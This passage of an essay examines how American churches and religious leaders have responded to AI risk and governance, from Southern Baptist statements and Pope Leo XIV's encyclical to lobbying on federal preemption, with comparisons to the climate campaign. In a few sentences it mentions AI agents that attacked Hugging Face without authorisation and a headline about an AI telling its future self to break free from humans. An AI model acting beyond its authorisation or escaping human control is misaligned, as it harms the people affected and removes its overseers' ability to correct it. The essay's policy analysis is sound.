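
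The drafters came from business, public policy, technology, ethics and theology. Each of their twelve articles states what the signatories affirm and deny. The signatories welcomed AI as an aid to human reasoning. They condemned its use for sexual pleasure and for "manipulative and coercive" handling of personal data, and they held that people can never pass moral responsibility to a machine. On that view, a company whose system harms someone cannot excuse itself by blaming the system's decision.

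The agency wanted to speak before AI had changed people's lives. Byers, who took part in the gene patent talks of the 1990s, thought this kind of moment was best for churches because neither they nor the companies had yet committed to a position. Russell Moore, who ran the agency in 2019, said that no issues kept him awake at night like those surrounding technology and AI. Twelve years earlier, he had told the Senate that Southern Baptists objected to tying Bible verses to a particular climate law. The AI statement avoided that objection because it did not call for any law.

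The 2019 signatories expected AI to outdo people at some things, but they did not treat this as a threat. "We do not fear what is to come," they wrote in the last article, because nothing that people create can thwart God's plan or take humanity's place. Kane and Perry's experiment on climate change gives some reason to think that such reassurance makes people less concerned. But the signatories also held humans responsible for AI, so it is hard to guess which message a churchgoer would take away.

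In another of their denials, the signatories wrote that nobody should use technology to "usurp or subvert the dominion and stewardship" that God gave to humans alone. A preacher could draw a much stronger warning from this. In the climate debate, scholars suspected that belief in dominion made Christians careless about nature. With AI, the same passage of Genesis gives Christians a reason to object to machines that take decisions away from humans, though the signatories did not draw this conclusion about superintelligence.

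Christianity Today also quoted people who thought the statement fell short. David Brenner, a lawyer and founding member of AI and Faith, a group that brings religious thinkers into debates about AI, called it "a pioneering move" but found it weaker on the practical problems of the newest technology. Tripp Parker, who led machine learning work at Amazon and had reviewed a draft, wanted more on how sin affects the people who build AI and a more positive account of what AI could do for society. So believers who worked in the technology industry were already carrying concerns about AI from the industry to churches and back.

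### A resolution with a small audience

In June 2023, messengers at the Southern Baptists' annual meeting adopted a resolution on AI and emerging technologies. A spokesperson for the ethics agency said that no national denomination had done so before (McWhorter 2023, *SBC messengers adopt 'historic' resolution on the ethics of AI*). The messengers called for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI (Baptist Standard, *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*) and affirmed that God alone can create life.

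Two weeks before the meeting, hundreds of AI scientists and company executives had signed a one-sentence warning that AI might cause human extinction. The Baptists' resolution did not take up that warning and stayed close to the principles of 2019. Brent Leatherwood, who by then ran the ethics agency, said the resolution would become the cornerstone of the agency's work on AI.

A vote at an annual meeting does not show that many church members were interested, and some leaders began to organise around AI before their audience was worried about it. The Gospel Coalition, a network of conservative evangelical pastors and churches, decided in 2023 to make AI a major focus. Collin Hansen, its editor in chief, recalled in a talk published by The Gospel Coalition (2026) that "we couldn't get anybody interested" in the subject in 2023 and 2024. He noticed a little more interest in 2025 and 2026.

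### The letter to President Trump

The ministers Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez were much more direct about the danger of losing control. In their open letter of 21 May 2025, they asked President Trump for useful AI tools but not uncontrollable machines. Both men had ties to him. Rodriguez, who leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, spoke at Trump's first inauguration. Moore, who is not related to Russell Moore of the ethics agency, founded a public relations firm and served on Trump's evangelical board during the 2016 campaign.

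The signatories wrote as supporters. TIME reported that they called Trump the world's leader "by Divine Providence" and said that the United States must win the AI race, though not "at any cost". They asked Trump to consider convening a council to discuss what AI should do as well as what it can do. Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* (2025) quotes another passage, in which they said they wanted AI development to accelerate responsibly, not slow down.

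It is unclear how the signatories would choose if these aims conflicted. Suppose a company could build a smarter-than-human system next year but would need five more years to learn how to control it. Refusing to build the system would mean slowing down, which the signatories had told the president they did not want.

The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters, who wrote the Patheos article, co-signed the letter. In the 1990s he had criticised the religious appeal against gene patents, partly because he thought its supporters treated nature as too sacred to alter. The AI letter suited him better. Its signatories called themselves "pro-science" and asked the government for guardrails, which Peters compared to stopping Frankenstein's work before the monster gets loose. His signature suggests that the warning could attract believers who usually defend new technology.

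The Future of Life Institute helped send the letter to journalists, which TIME took as a sign of growing ties between religious and AI safety groups. This is good evidence that the two sides were working together. It does not show that the Institute wrote the letter or persuaded the signatories of their views, and Johnnie Moore already knew how to get publicity.

Outsiders had also helped to start the Evangelical Environmental Network in 1993, but its leaders belonged to the evangelical left, so conservatives could easily treat them as strangers. Johnnie Moore and Rodriguez were conservative insiders. Conservative churchgoers who heard of the letter would see that they could worry about AI and still support Trump. Climate campaigners never managed to send a similar signal after 2008.

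### Two statements in one week

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that companies could develop it safely and controllably. Peters counted more than 91,000 signatures within weeks, including that of Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop modern AI. The religious signatories included Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

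They signed as individuals, not on behalf of any denomination, alongside scientists, politicians and celebrities. The text contained no theology. It was the clearest demand about catastrophic risk that any religious leader had signed.

On 22 October 2025, Jews and Christians who had met at the Vatican's invitation published a very different document, which Peters also quotes. They proposed safeguards under five headings: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good. They rejected AI systems that replace friends, romantic partners or religious authorities, and they objected to addictive design. Most parents and pastors could recognise these harms without imagining a technology that did not yet exist.

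Peters welcomed both documents. A person can support both a ban on superintelligence and a ban on addictive chatbots, but they require different laws. Signing a statement on dignity does not mean that a religious leader has agreed to stop the development of superintelligence.

### *Magnifica Humanitas*

The Vatican had worked on AI for several years before Pope Leo XIV wrote about it. In February 2020 its Pontifical Academy for Life joined Microsoft and IBM in signing the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a list of principles such as transparency and impartiality. Jewish and Muslim leaders came to Rome to sign it in January 2023. Two years later, two Vatican departments published a long note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*. TIME quotes their warning that AI could be more seductive than the idols of scripture because it seems to speak. In a passage on autonomous weapons, the departments also mentioned researchers'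 fear that such machines could threaten humanity's survival, and wrote that the danger demanded serious attention.

Leo XIV became pope in May 2025 and soon compared AI to a new industrial revolution. Leo XIII had responded to the first one in 1891 with *Rerum Novarum*, which began modern Catholic social teaching, the Church's body of thought on work, property and justice. Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican published it on 25 May, according to Brockhaus (2026) in *'Magnifica Humanitas'*. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, took part in its presentation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) compared the document to Pope Francis's on climate change.

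Leo built the encyclical around two construction projects in the Bible. At Babel, a few people build a tower for their own glory. In the book of Nehemiah, the people of Jerusalem rebuild their city's walls together, each group repairing a stretch. Leo thinks AI companies are following the example of Babel, because a few people make decisions for everyone and value efficiency above human dignity.

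Pope Leo asked for retraining and new kinds of taxation to address AI's effects on work, and he ruled out letting machines make lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions in war. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* reports his call to "disarm" AI, by which he meant freeing it from armed, commercial and intellectual competition. He wanted countries to agree on a framework to curb the technological arms race, and he thought prudence might sometimes require adopting AI more slowly.

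Leo was also sceptical of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. He argued that if a few companies choose those values in private, even a better-behaved system will impose their vision on everyone else. Many alignment researchers accept that this is a problem, but they also worry about systems that do not do what their makers want, a risk his argument does not cover.

Leo came close to that worry when he observed that developers "cultivate" current AI systems more than they build them, since nobody designs every detail. People who fear a loss of control often begin with the same fact. If engineers do not specify how a system works inside, they can't be sure that it will keep behaving well once it is far more capable than they are. Leo did not take this further step, and he did not discuss superintelligence, artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that could match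 humans at almost any intellectual task), or biological weapons.

### What people made of the encyclical

The encyclical disappointed several writers on AI risk. *What the Pope got wrong* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compared parts of it to an AI ethics paper from 2022, citing its attention to biased algorithms, water use and control over data. The article also argued that retraining would be useless if AI replaced most workers. It pointed out that *Antiqua et Nova* had discussed AGI and catastrophic risk, and that Benanti had publicly called for oversight of superintelligence, so the Vatican's own staff knew the arguments. Häggström, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, could forgive the encyclical's other faults for the sake of an alliance against reckless developers, but he thought its silence on existential risk was worse.

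Leo may have had good reasons for leaving it out. Popes write encyclicals to last for generations, and a forecast about technology can look foolish within five years. One reader replied to Transformer that nobody knew whether progress would continue at the same speed, and that warnings that seemed exaggerated might do harm. These reasons are stronger for superintelligence than for biological weapons, which already exist and have long been condemned by the Church.

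The critics also underrated the passage on the arms race. An international agreement that slowed competition between AI companies would reduce the pressure to build superintelligence quickly, whatever the reason for signing it. But a Catholic who reads only the encyclical would not learn why some scientists urgently want such an agreement.

The evangelical leader Russell Moore also supported Pope Leo's encyclical. In Christianity Today's *All Christians Should Listen to Pope Leo on AI*, he called it a protest that "this Protestant can gladly join". He agreed with Leo that people becoming more like machines was a greater danger than machines becoming too much like people. Evangelicals in the 1980s would have found it hard to imagine one of their leaders recommending an encyclical so warmly.

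Some Catholics were more hopeful about AI. Four months after the encyclical, Crisis Magazine, a conservative Catholic publication, ran a "Christian case for AI". Primeau (2026), in *Logos-Like Machines*, expected AI to transform society in both foreseeable and unforeseeable ways. He thought it might matter even more that AI would prompt a serious conversation about human nature and destiny.

Reviews by writers do not show what ordinary Catholics think. Researchers interviewed some of the same people before and after *Laudato Si'* was published, and even then found only small changes. No one seems to have published a comparable study of *Magnifica Humanitas*, so there is no way yet to tell whether it has changed Catholics' minds about AI.

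In 2015, party loyalty limited how far Francis could move Catholics on the climate, and it could limit Leo's influence on AI too. Worry about AI was not divided by party when Palm and colleagues measured it in 2024, so fewer Catholics would have had to choose between their pope and their politics. That could change quickly. TIME noted in 2025 that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had warned that regulation could make the United States lose its lead over China. If Republican politicians use that argument against Leo, conservative Catholics may decide that he is not a reliable guide to AI, as some decided about Francis on the climate.

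### Southern Baptists in June 2026

Two weeks after the encyclical came out, Southern Baptist leaders published their own statement on AI. Pastors, professors and representatives of the denomination's national bodies had met on 10 April in Brentwood, Tennessee, at the headquarters of the denomination's publishing house, Lifeway Christian Resources. Jason Thacker, a seminary professor who heads the research institute of the denomination's ethics agency, was the main drafter. Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) lists among its supporters the presidents of Lifeway, the ethics agency and all six Southern Baptist seminaries.

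The drafters advised ministers to tell their congregations when they use AI, check what it produces, and never present its work as their own. They also told ministers to be very careful about typing members' personal information into a chatbot. They said AI should never replace counselling or personal mentoring, because ministry requires one person to care for another. The drafters cited Lifeway Research's survey of churchgoers, so they were answering a worry that members had expressed.

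The drafters did not discuss AI systems that escape control, AI-assisted weapons or extinction. Like the signatories of 2019, they took comfort in God's rule over history, and wrote that "nothing will be created that surprises Him". A minister with a question about superintelligence would find little in the statement beyond that reassurance and a reminder that people are responsible for what they make. The drafters left these dangers out because the statement was about ministry, and they referred readers to the earlier documents for broader ethics, but those documents do not cover the dangers either.

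The statement came out on 8 June, the day before the annual meeting opened in Orlando, according to The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* (2026). The messengers did not vote on it, and they adopted no resolution on AI, although Porter (2026), in *Resolutions Committee Releases Slate for 2026 SBC Annual Meeting*, had listed artificial intelligence among the topics.

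He was probably thinking of the resolution on "the physically gathered church in a digital age", one of the eleven listed in Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026). The messengers approved of digital tools as aids to ministry and declared that online participation cannot replace meeting in person. The text in the Southern Baptist Convention's *Proposed Resolutions* refers to "digital technologies" and never to AI, so it would apply equally to a livestreamed service.

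Messengers can also propose motions from the floor. They made thirty in 2026, and Biblical Recorder (2026) described motions on alcohol, vaccines for missionaries, music and the denomination's finances, but none on AI. The messengers were so tired of study groups that they set aside nine of the ten motions that asked for one. They might well have set aside a proposal to study AI too.

The committee's chairman, Hunter Baker, told Porter that it had worked only with resolutions that members submitted and had written none itself. There may have been no vote on superintelligence because nobody submitted a resolution on it, or because the committee passed one over. The largest Protestant denomination in the country had taken no collective position on catastrophic risk, three years after it claimed to be the first to speak on AI.

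### Questions from the pews

Interest grew sharply in the autumn, after the July attack on Hugging Face and the Anthropic researcher's early September warning about extinction. Within about a month, religious newspapers, magazines and blogs in Britain and the United States were publishing articles on whether AI could end humanity.

On 16 September, Christianity Today published Russell Moore's *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (2026). Its subtitle said that the heads of the most influential AI companies agreed their systems were almost beyond human control, and asked why no one cared. Moore had written in May about what AI does to the soul. In the September article, he asked Christians to consider that people they disliked might be right about a danger.

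That argument is interesting for an evangelical audience because many conservative Christians learned to doubt climate science from broadcasters who questioned campaigners' motives. Russell Moore conceded that it looked bad but urged his readers to look past that. Gavin Merrifield of Christians in Science, by contrast, had told Evangelicals Now that he was cynical about the companies' calls for caution.

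Russell Moore had long been preparing for the subject. As a professor, he had asked his students whether a church could baptise a robot. *What must AI do to be saved?*, an Evangelicals Now essay about an exam of this kind, explains that the exam was meant to show how students reasoned from the Bible about something for which they had no ready slogans. It concludes that the church is still not ready, and that anyone who talks seriously about AI may sound like a science fiction writer.

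Some pastors spoke about AI because their members had already raised the subject. *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, the pastor of a Baptist church of about 150 people in Orangeburg, South Carolina. Hutchinson preached from the Book of Revelation and warned that "AI wants to be God". He told Higgins that questions from his congregation had prompted the sermon, and that in roughly fifty years of preaching he had never heard so much anxiety about anything, including wars and the economy.

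In the evangelical climate campaign of 2006, national leaders signed a statement and hoped it would reach their members. In Orangeburg, concern seems to have moved the other way, from the members to the pulpit. One church picked by a reporter cannot show how common this is, but the case fits Hansen's recollection that audiences became more interested only after leaders had been trying for two years. It also suggests that news about AI did more to interest audiences than the leaders' statements had.

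Hutchinson's sermon also shows how churchgoers can hear a scientist's warning about AI mainly as confirmation of a prophecy. He told Higgins that when people hear predictions of doom, they conclude that the preacher and the Bible must have been right. Such listeners may take the danger very seriously and still see no reason to ask Congress for anything, since they believe Revelation already describes how events will turn out.

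In December, N. T. Wright, a British New Testament scholar, warned that AI posed serious challenges to human flourishing and urged Christians not to surrender the responsibility God had given them, according to The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026). He wanted Christians to worry about these challenges rather than speculate about the Antichrist, which he called a "very American" concern. Like the signatories of 2019, he based his objection on the duties God gave human beings, so it does not depend on any particular reading of Revelation.

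### Believers who disagree

Many Christians think the churches should spend more time using AI and less time fearing it. The Christian Post's *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026), an opinion article, asks how Christians can capture the technology "for the glory of God and the advancement of the Gospel". Some, such as the staff of Gloo, work on this for a living. For *Is AI going to kill us?* (Ross, 2026), The Christian Chronicle, a newspaper for the Churches of Christ, put the title's question to Wes Woodell, a "cybermissionary" who founded a church technology business.

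People like Woodell have a financial interest in churches adopting AI, but they also know the technology better than most pastors do. Their case for present tools is strong. A program that translates a sermon into Swahili is useful, but that has no bearing on whether a company could control a system that outperforms its engineers. Johnnie Moore and Rodriguez supported the first kind of AI and opposed the second in the same sentence.

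Other believers hold that no machine can rival a person. Leo argues in the encyclical that real intelligence grows through having a body, working, loving and taking responsibility, and that AI only imitates some of its functions. The Brentwood drafters likewise insisted on a firm line between humans and machines. These claims, like Vinay Samuel's argument that AI cannot become conscious, are about what machines are, but churchgoers could mistake them for limits on what machines can do.

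A third objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that is happening now. *The price of AI's techno-religious promises*, a column in the mainline Protestant magazine The Christian Century, argues that the AI industry is asking society to sacrifice its workers and the environment. The Religion Prof blog's *Agentic AI Apocalypse?* (2026) says "This Is Not Skynet", referring to the murderous computer network in the Terminator films, and directs attention to the people who control AI. Both follow a long religious tradition of asking who profits from a new technology and who is harmed by it.

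The point about human control is right for most of the damage AI has done so far, because some person or company chose to release or misuse the system. It is weaker as a guide to future risks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without authorisation, and several companies are trying to build systems that need less supervision, so the people in charge of AI systems may come to have less say in what those systems do.

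Whether the two kinds of concern compete depends on the setting. An 82-page encyclical has room for both lost jobs and superintelligence. A church that passes eleven resolutions a year, or a pastor who devotes one Sunday to AI, has to choose, and so far most have chosen the harms their members can already see.

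## What follows for AI governance that needs broad support?

Like most churches that speak about AI, the religious groups that lobby on AI law have concentrated on visible harms. Their biggest fight has been over federal preemption, in which a national law stops US states from making their own rules. States have passed most American AI laws, so preemption would remove many of the protections these groups support.

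### What religious lobbying has achieved

In 2025 Republicans in Congress twice tried to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the first measure from a large tax and spending bill. In November House Republicans considered adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill, and President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in a post, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Six days after the post, 43 faith leaders asked Congress to reject the measure.

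Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, published their letter. The signatories included Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), Mat Staver, founder of the conservative legal group Liberty Counsel, the leaders of a Latter-day Saint women's group, and nearly twenty rabbis. They argued mainly that state governments are closer to the people and that Congress should not slip such a measure into a bill it has to pass. They wanted protection for children and workers, and did not mention superintelligence or loss of control.

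In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defence bill would not include preemption. MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* credits state lawmakers, parents, unions and whistleblowers as well as faith leaders. On the same day as the faith leaders' letter, 280 state lawmakers, 103 of them Republicans, sent their own, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *280 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. Congress never voted on the measure, so there is no record of which members changed their minds or why. The faith leaders may have helped, but nobody can show that the result would have been different without them. The 99–1 vote would certainly have gone the same way without them or any other single group.

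The victory also didn't last. In December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In late November, the privacy group EPIC was still fighting preemption (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

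A Senate draft from September 2026 could split religious lobbyists. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would let the federal government block dangerous AI models but would also override state laws. Lobbyists who care most about a state's child safety law have a reason to oppose the bill, while those who care most about superintelligence have a reason to accept it. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group with many Christian allies, joined secular AI safety groups in signing a letter that called for binding federal safety standards and for states to keep the right to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories also told the Senate that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", which few religious lobbyists had said before.

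Campaigns on chatbots have achieved less. Chow (2025), in *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*, reported for TIME that in 2025 a coalition including the NAE urged the House to rein in chatbots. The Institute for Family Studies worked on the details of a bill. Michael Toscano, who runs its technology programme, co-leads the Faith Family Technology network, a weekly meeting of policy writers, technologists and religious leaders. Chow reports that a working group from the network shaped the final text of Senator Josh Hawley's bill on AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or partners. This is the clearest case of religious influence on an AI bill, because a small group can change a draft. But Chow's account probably came from the network itself, and in September 2026 the signatories of the Senate letter still listed chatbot protections for children among the measures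 Congress had yet to take up.

National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* describes a warm reception for the pope's encyclical. Most of the evidence comes from people who lobby for the Church, such as Anthony Granado of the US bishops' conference, who said everyone he talked to was excited about Pope Leo. The two bills he hoped the encyclical would help, on children's online safety and on job losses from AI, date from 2025, so the encyclical did not inspire them, and neither had become law. In Minnesota, legislative staff asked the Catholic conference's chaplain to lead a study group on the encyclical, which at least shows that they wanted to read it. The state enacted a social media law that the conference supported, but a ban on recreational chatbots for minors, which the bishops also supported, failed. McLellan's *Bill Gates and Silicon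 Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* lists new admirers, but endorsing the encyclical does not commit a politician to vote for any bill.

So far, religious groups have been on the winning side when they tried to stop a measure, but they have not got the new federal laws they wanted. American politics favours people trying to block a measure, as supporters of a ban on human cloning found in the early 2000s. Supporters of rules on superintelligence would face the same disadvantage, because those rules would need a new law.

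### How good is the comparison with climate change?

The 2006 climate campaign is a warning for anyone who hopes churches will support AI rules. The two cases differ in several ways, not all of which make church support easier to win for AI.

Party loyalty matters most, as it did on climate change, but voters have hardly divided by party over AI rules. Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman, cites a Gallup survey in which 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. That 9-point gap compares with 54 points on whether humans are causing climate change. The comparison slightly understates the partisan division over AI, since it is easier to agree with "rules for safety" in general than with a particular rule.

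Party leaders are further apart, and Republican leaders also disagree among themselves. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described Trump as having "zero interest in hand-wringing about dystopian risks". That same week, Vice President JD Vance warned of a "Frankenstein", according to *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (CBN News, 2026), and *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026) called a political response to AI increasingly urgent. Republican leaders were divided over climate change too, until Democrats took the presidency and made it a Democratic issue. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). If they write the main AI bill, Republican churchgoers may start to see AI rules as the other party's cause.

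No religious campaign against AI rules matches the Cornwall Alliance's campaign against climate laws. Americans for Prosperity (2026), a free-market group that also fought the climate bills of 2009 and 2010, gathered more than forty signatures for a January letter supporting temporary preemption. Independent Women (2026) published a similar letter in March, with about thirty signatures, that blamed activists for a "fear-based narrative". The signatories came from think tanks, trade associations and campaign groups, and none signed for a church or ministry. The industry also has plenty of money. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology executives and investors, had raised more than $140 million with its affiliates by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

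Business opponents of climate laws found religious allies in 2005, and business opponents of AI laws could do the same. Peter Thiel has already linked AI regulation to the Antichrist, although Andrea Sparks, who campaigns against online child exploitation in Texas, told Chow that his remarks "blew my mind". ChurchLeaders' *AI Conference Explores How Christians Can Shape the Future of Tech* reported that Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel who now works for the church technology company Gloo, urged Christians to "run to AI". But he also said that companies should release systems only when they are ready, and he accepted regulation once it is clear how people use them. His optimism about a technology is very different from Beisner's attack on climate science.

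Christian media have also treated the two issues differently. In September 2026 the Christian Broadcasting Network ran *'Gambling with Our Lives'* (CBN News, 2026), which reported that AI executives agreed the technology was developing dangerously fast. The Family Research Council belonged to the coalition that called environmentalism destructive, but its news site, The Washington Stand, now publishes commentary that treats building data centres as a question of stewardship. A few articles don't show what most Christian programmes say about AI, and nobody seems to have measured it.

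The costs of limiting carbon and of regulating AI also fall on different people. A cap on carbon would have raised petrol and electricity prices for nearly everyone, while a rule that stops a company from releasing an uncontrollable AI system costs that company and its investors first. Households already feel some costs of AI itself. Data centres used 40% of Virginia's electricity in 2024, and three-quarters of the state's voters blame them for rising bills, according to The Washington Stand. CBN News made the same complaint in the headline *You're Paying for AI in Your Electric Bill*.

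That advantage could shrink. Americans for Prosperity argues that companies pass compliance costs on to their customers. A pause in AI development would also lower the value of many people's pensions and delay any new medicines AI would deliver. *The AI ethics debate looks different from Manila* (DeLashmutt, 2026), a column about religious institutions, argues that resisting AI may be a luxury for churches and seminaries with little money. The Cornwall Alliance made a related point about cheap energy. People who want to limit AI will need an answer to this argument, such as treating a translation program differently from a system that nobody can control.

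For now, harm from AI is easier to see than harm from carbon dioxide. In Texas, Pastor Michael Grayston led a discussion at his church about teenagers who turn to AI companions when they need someone to talk to. The Washington Stand's *When the Machines Move Next Door* (2026) describes residents of Chesapeake, Virginia, who spoke against a proposed data centre for more than two hours at a council hearing. Catastrophic risks are harder to see, because churchgoers can't observe an AI system that might escape control in three years' time. In this respect, superintelligence is harder to campaign on than climate change was in 2006, when campaigners could point to temperature records.

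Experts also agree less about AI than they did about climate change. By 2006, climate scientists were close to unanimous that humans were warming the planet. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, led by Katja Grace, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, while at least a third put it at 10% or more. AI has advanced a great deal since then and some researchers have become more worried, but they still disagree. The Cornwall Alliance had to look hard for scientists who doubted climate change, whereas an opponent of AI rules can quote well-known researchers who think the fear is exaggerated. A pastor who hears both sides may decide, as many did in 2006, that this is not a battle for the church.

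Many warnings about AI come from the companies that would have to follow the rules, whereas oil companies mostly funded efforts to cast doubt on climate change. This difference helps the people who warn about AI, though some believers suspect that the companies' warnings are a sales pitch.

AI starts from a better position than climate change did, mainly because voters have not divided by party and no religious opposition has organised. Neither advantage is secure, since Republican opinion on climate change shifted within two years.

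### Should policymakers seek out religious groups?

Supporters often begin by pointing out that clergy are trusted and have a weekly audience. But trusted white evangelical pastors would mostly have passed on doubt about climate change, and the trust that Francis Collins gained by speaking of his faith did little to make people more willing to get vaccinated. Pastors are more worried than their members about AI in general, so supporters can reply that pastors would pass on the warning this time, though nobody has asked a good sample of pastors about superintelligence.

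A second argument concerns legitimacy. The 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a ban until there was strong public support, and about seven in ten Americans belong to a religion. A country that gave up a powerful technology for years would need its people to accept the decision even if rivals kept developing it. Nina Lutz, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, interviewed 40 faith leaders and told Chow they felt that religious and other communities "were being left behind" in the rush to invest in AI. One objection is that ordinary elections also give believers a voice. Supporters answer that AI rarely decides elections and that officials settle most of the details between elections.

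Religious groups also raise questions that technical bodies tend to avoid, as theologians did in bioethics before they lost influence there. Michael Baggot, a Catholic priest and professor in Rome, argues that work matters for the "interior growth and community ties" it fosters as well as for what it produces. If he is right, paying people whom AI has replaced would not make up for their loss, and a panel of economists could calculate the payment without discussing this.

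Critics object that a law binds people who don't share the faith behind it. The philosopher John Rawls argued that citizens may use religious arguments in politics as long as they also, in due course, give reasons that people of other beliefs could accept. The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff replied that this is unfair to believers who think they ought to base their political decisions on their faith. The preemption letter would have satisfied Rawls, since an atheist can accept its arguments about states' rights and child safety. That probably made it easier to collect signatures from both Liberty Counsel and liberal rabbis, but it also meant that the letter contained little that a secular group could not have written.

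The most uncomfortable objection is that campaigners may use believers as instruments. The Future of Life Institute hosts the evangelical letter to President Trump on its website (*Christianity in the Age of AI*, 2025). Faith Leaders for Secure AI, an AI safety campaign, recruits clergy as signatories and offers them a packet of pastoral material. A draft of its web page left space for a quotation from a New York Times feature that had not yet been published. None of this is dishonest, and every campaign looks for allies and publicity. Defenders of these campaigns can add that churches were writing about AI before the groups approached them. But opponents of the evangelical climate campaign drew attention to its secular funders, and the best protection against such criticism is to publish who pays for what from the start. Believers should also be free to reach conclusions that their allies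 dislike.

Leaders may also speak for members who disagree with them. In November 2025, for example, the American Catholic bishops voted 216 to 5 to oppose "the indiscriminate mass deportation of people". In a poll of Catholic voters taken the same week for EWTN News, a Catholic broadcaster, 54% supported detaining and deporting unauthorised immigrants on a broad scale and 30% opposed it. The questions differ, since a voter could favour deportations on a broad scale and still object to indiscriminate ones. Even so, a senator who relied on the bishops' vote to gauge Catholic opinion would have badly misjudged it.

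Bishops can reply that their job is to teach and that they never claimed to be reporting what Catholics think. That is a good defence of their right to speak, but it also means that politicians should not count every Catholic as a supporter of the bishops' position. On preemption, the leaders' views seem to have been close to the public's. Americans for Responsible Innovation reported a poll by the Institute for Family Studies in which Americans opposed adding preemption to the defence bill by three to one. However, the institute was campaigning against the measure, and the reported results are broken down by party, age and income but not by religion. Nobody knows how large the gap between leaders and members is on superintelligence, because pollsters haven't asked the members.

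Parties and companies may also capture religious leaders. The ministers who wrote to Trump praised him warmly, which may have helped get his attention but would make it awkward to oppose him later. Brad Littlejohn, who co-leads the Faith Family Technology network, told Chow that a growing number of conservative Christians now realise they disagree with the administration's rush to build AI. Closeness to a party doesn't always keep leaders quiet, since the NAE and Liberty Counsel opposed preemption six days after the president publicly asked for a single federal standard.

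Companies have begun to seek out clergy. Anthropic held a series of meetings with religious leaders in 2026 on how its models could draw on different wisdom traditions, according to Deseret News (2026), and Chloe Lubinski, who works at Anthropic, spoke at a session on how Christians should respond to AI. Camosy (2026), in *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*, argues that many people in the AI companies share the Catholic Church's view of human beings. If so, refusing to meet them would waste a chance to influence how the systems behave. But a company that chooses the guests and the agenda will probably discuss how its chatbot should answer moral questions, and not whether it should build the next model. Clergy who attend could ask to publish what they advised and what the company did about it.

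Finally, "faith communities" can easily come to mean the largest ones. The preemption letter's signatories were unusually varied and included a Buddhist group, but none signed on behalf of a Muslim, Hindu or Sikh organisation. Consulting only religious groups also leaves out the about three in ten Americans who have no religion. Governments can address both gaps by inviting secular ethical and community groups on the same terms as religious ones, and by looking for the people missing from the list instead of waiting for them to write in.

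### Ways of taking part

Religious people can take part in AI policy in several ways, and each has been tried on other subjects.

| Form | What past cases show | What is untested for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony to lawmakers | Evangelicals testified on opposite sides of the climate debate in 2007, and no climate law followed | Whether it changes any votes |
| Seats on an advisory body | President Bush's bioethics council made its disagreements clearer but did not settle them | Whether clergy would change the advice |
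| Citizens' assembly | Ireland's assembly on abortion came close to the later national vote | Whether its conclusions would persuade churchgoers who weren't there |
| Course in a congregation | Climate lectures at evangelical colleges changed students' answers, at one college for at least a month | Whether it changes beliefs or leads to action |

Testifying takes few resources and puts an argument on the public record, but it favours organisations with an office in Washington. An advisory seat lasts longer. According to Fox News, the ministers who wrote to Trump would have accepted either a new council or an existing body. Either would depend heavily on who appointed its members, and a president could fill it with friends.

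A citizens' assembly avoids that problem because organisers choose its members at random, roughly in proportion to the population. Members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question over several weekends and vote on recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens heard from the Catholic bishops and Atheist Ireland, among others, before it voted on abortion in 2017. In that vote, 64% favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, at least in early pregnancy, and in the 2018 referendum 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The bishops lost, but they had the same chance as everyone else to persuade the members. An assembly on AI would also include believers who rarely attend services and whom no pastor can reach. It would be a poor way to mobilise churches, because its members speak only for themselves.

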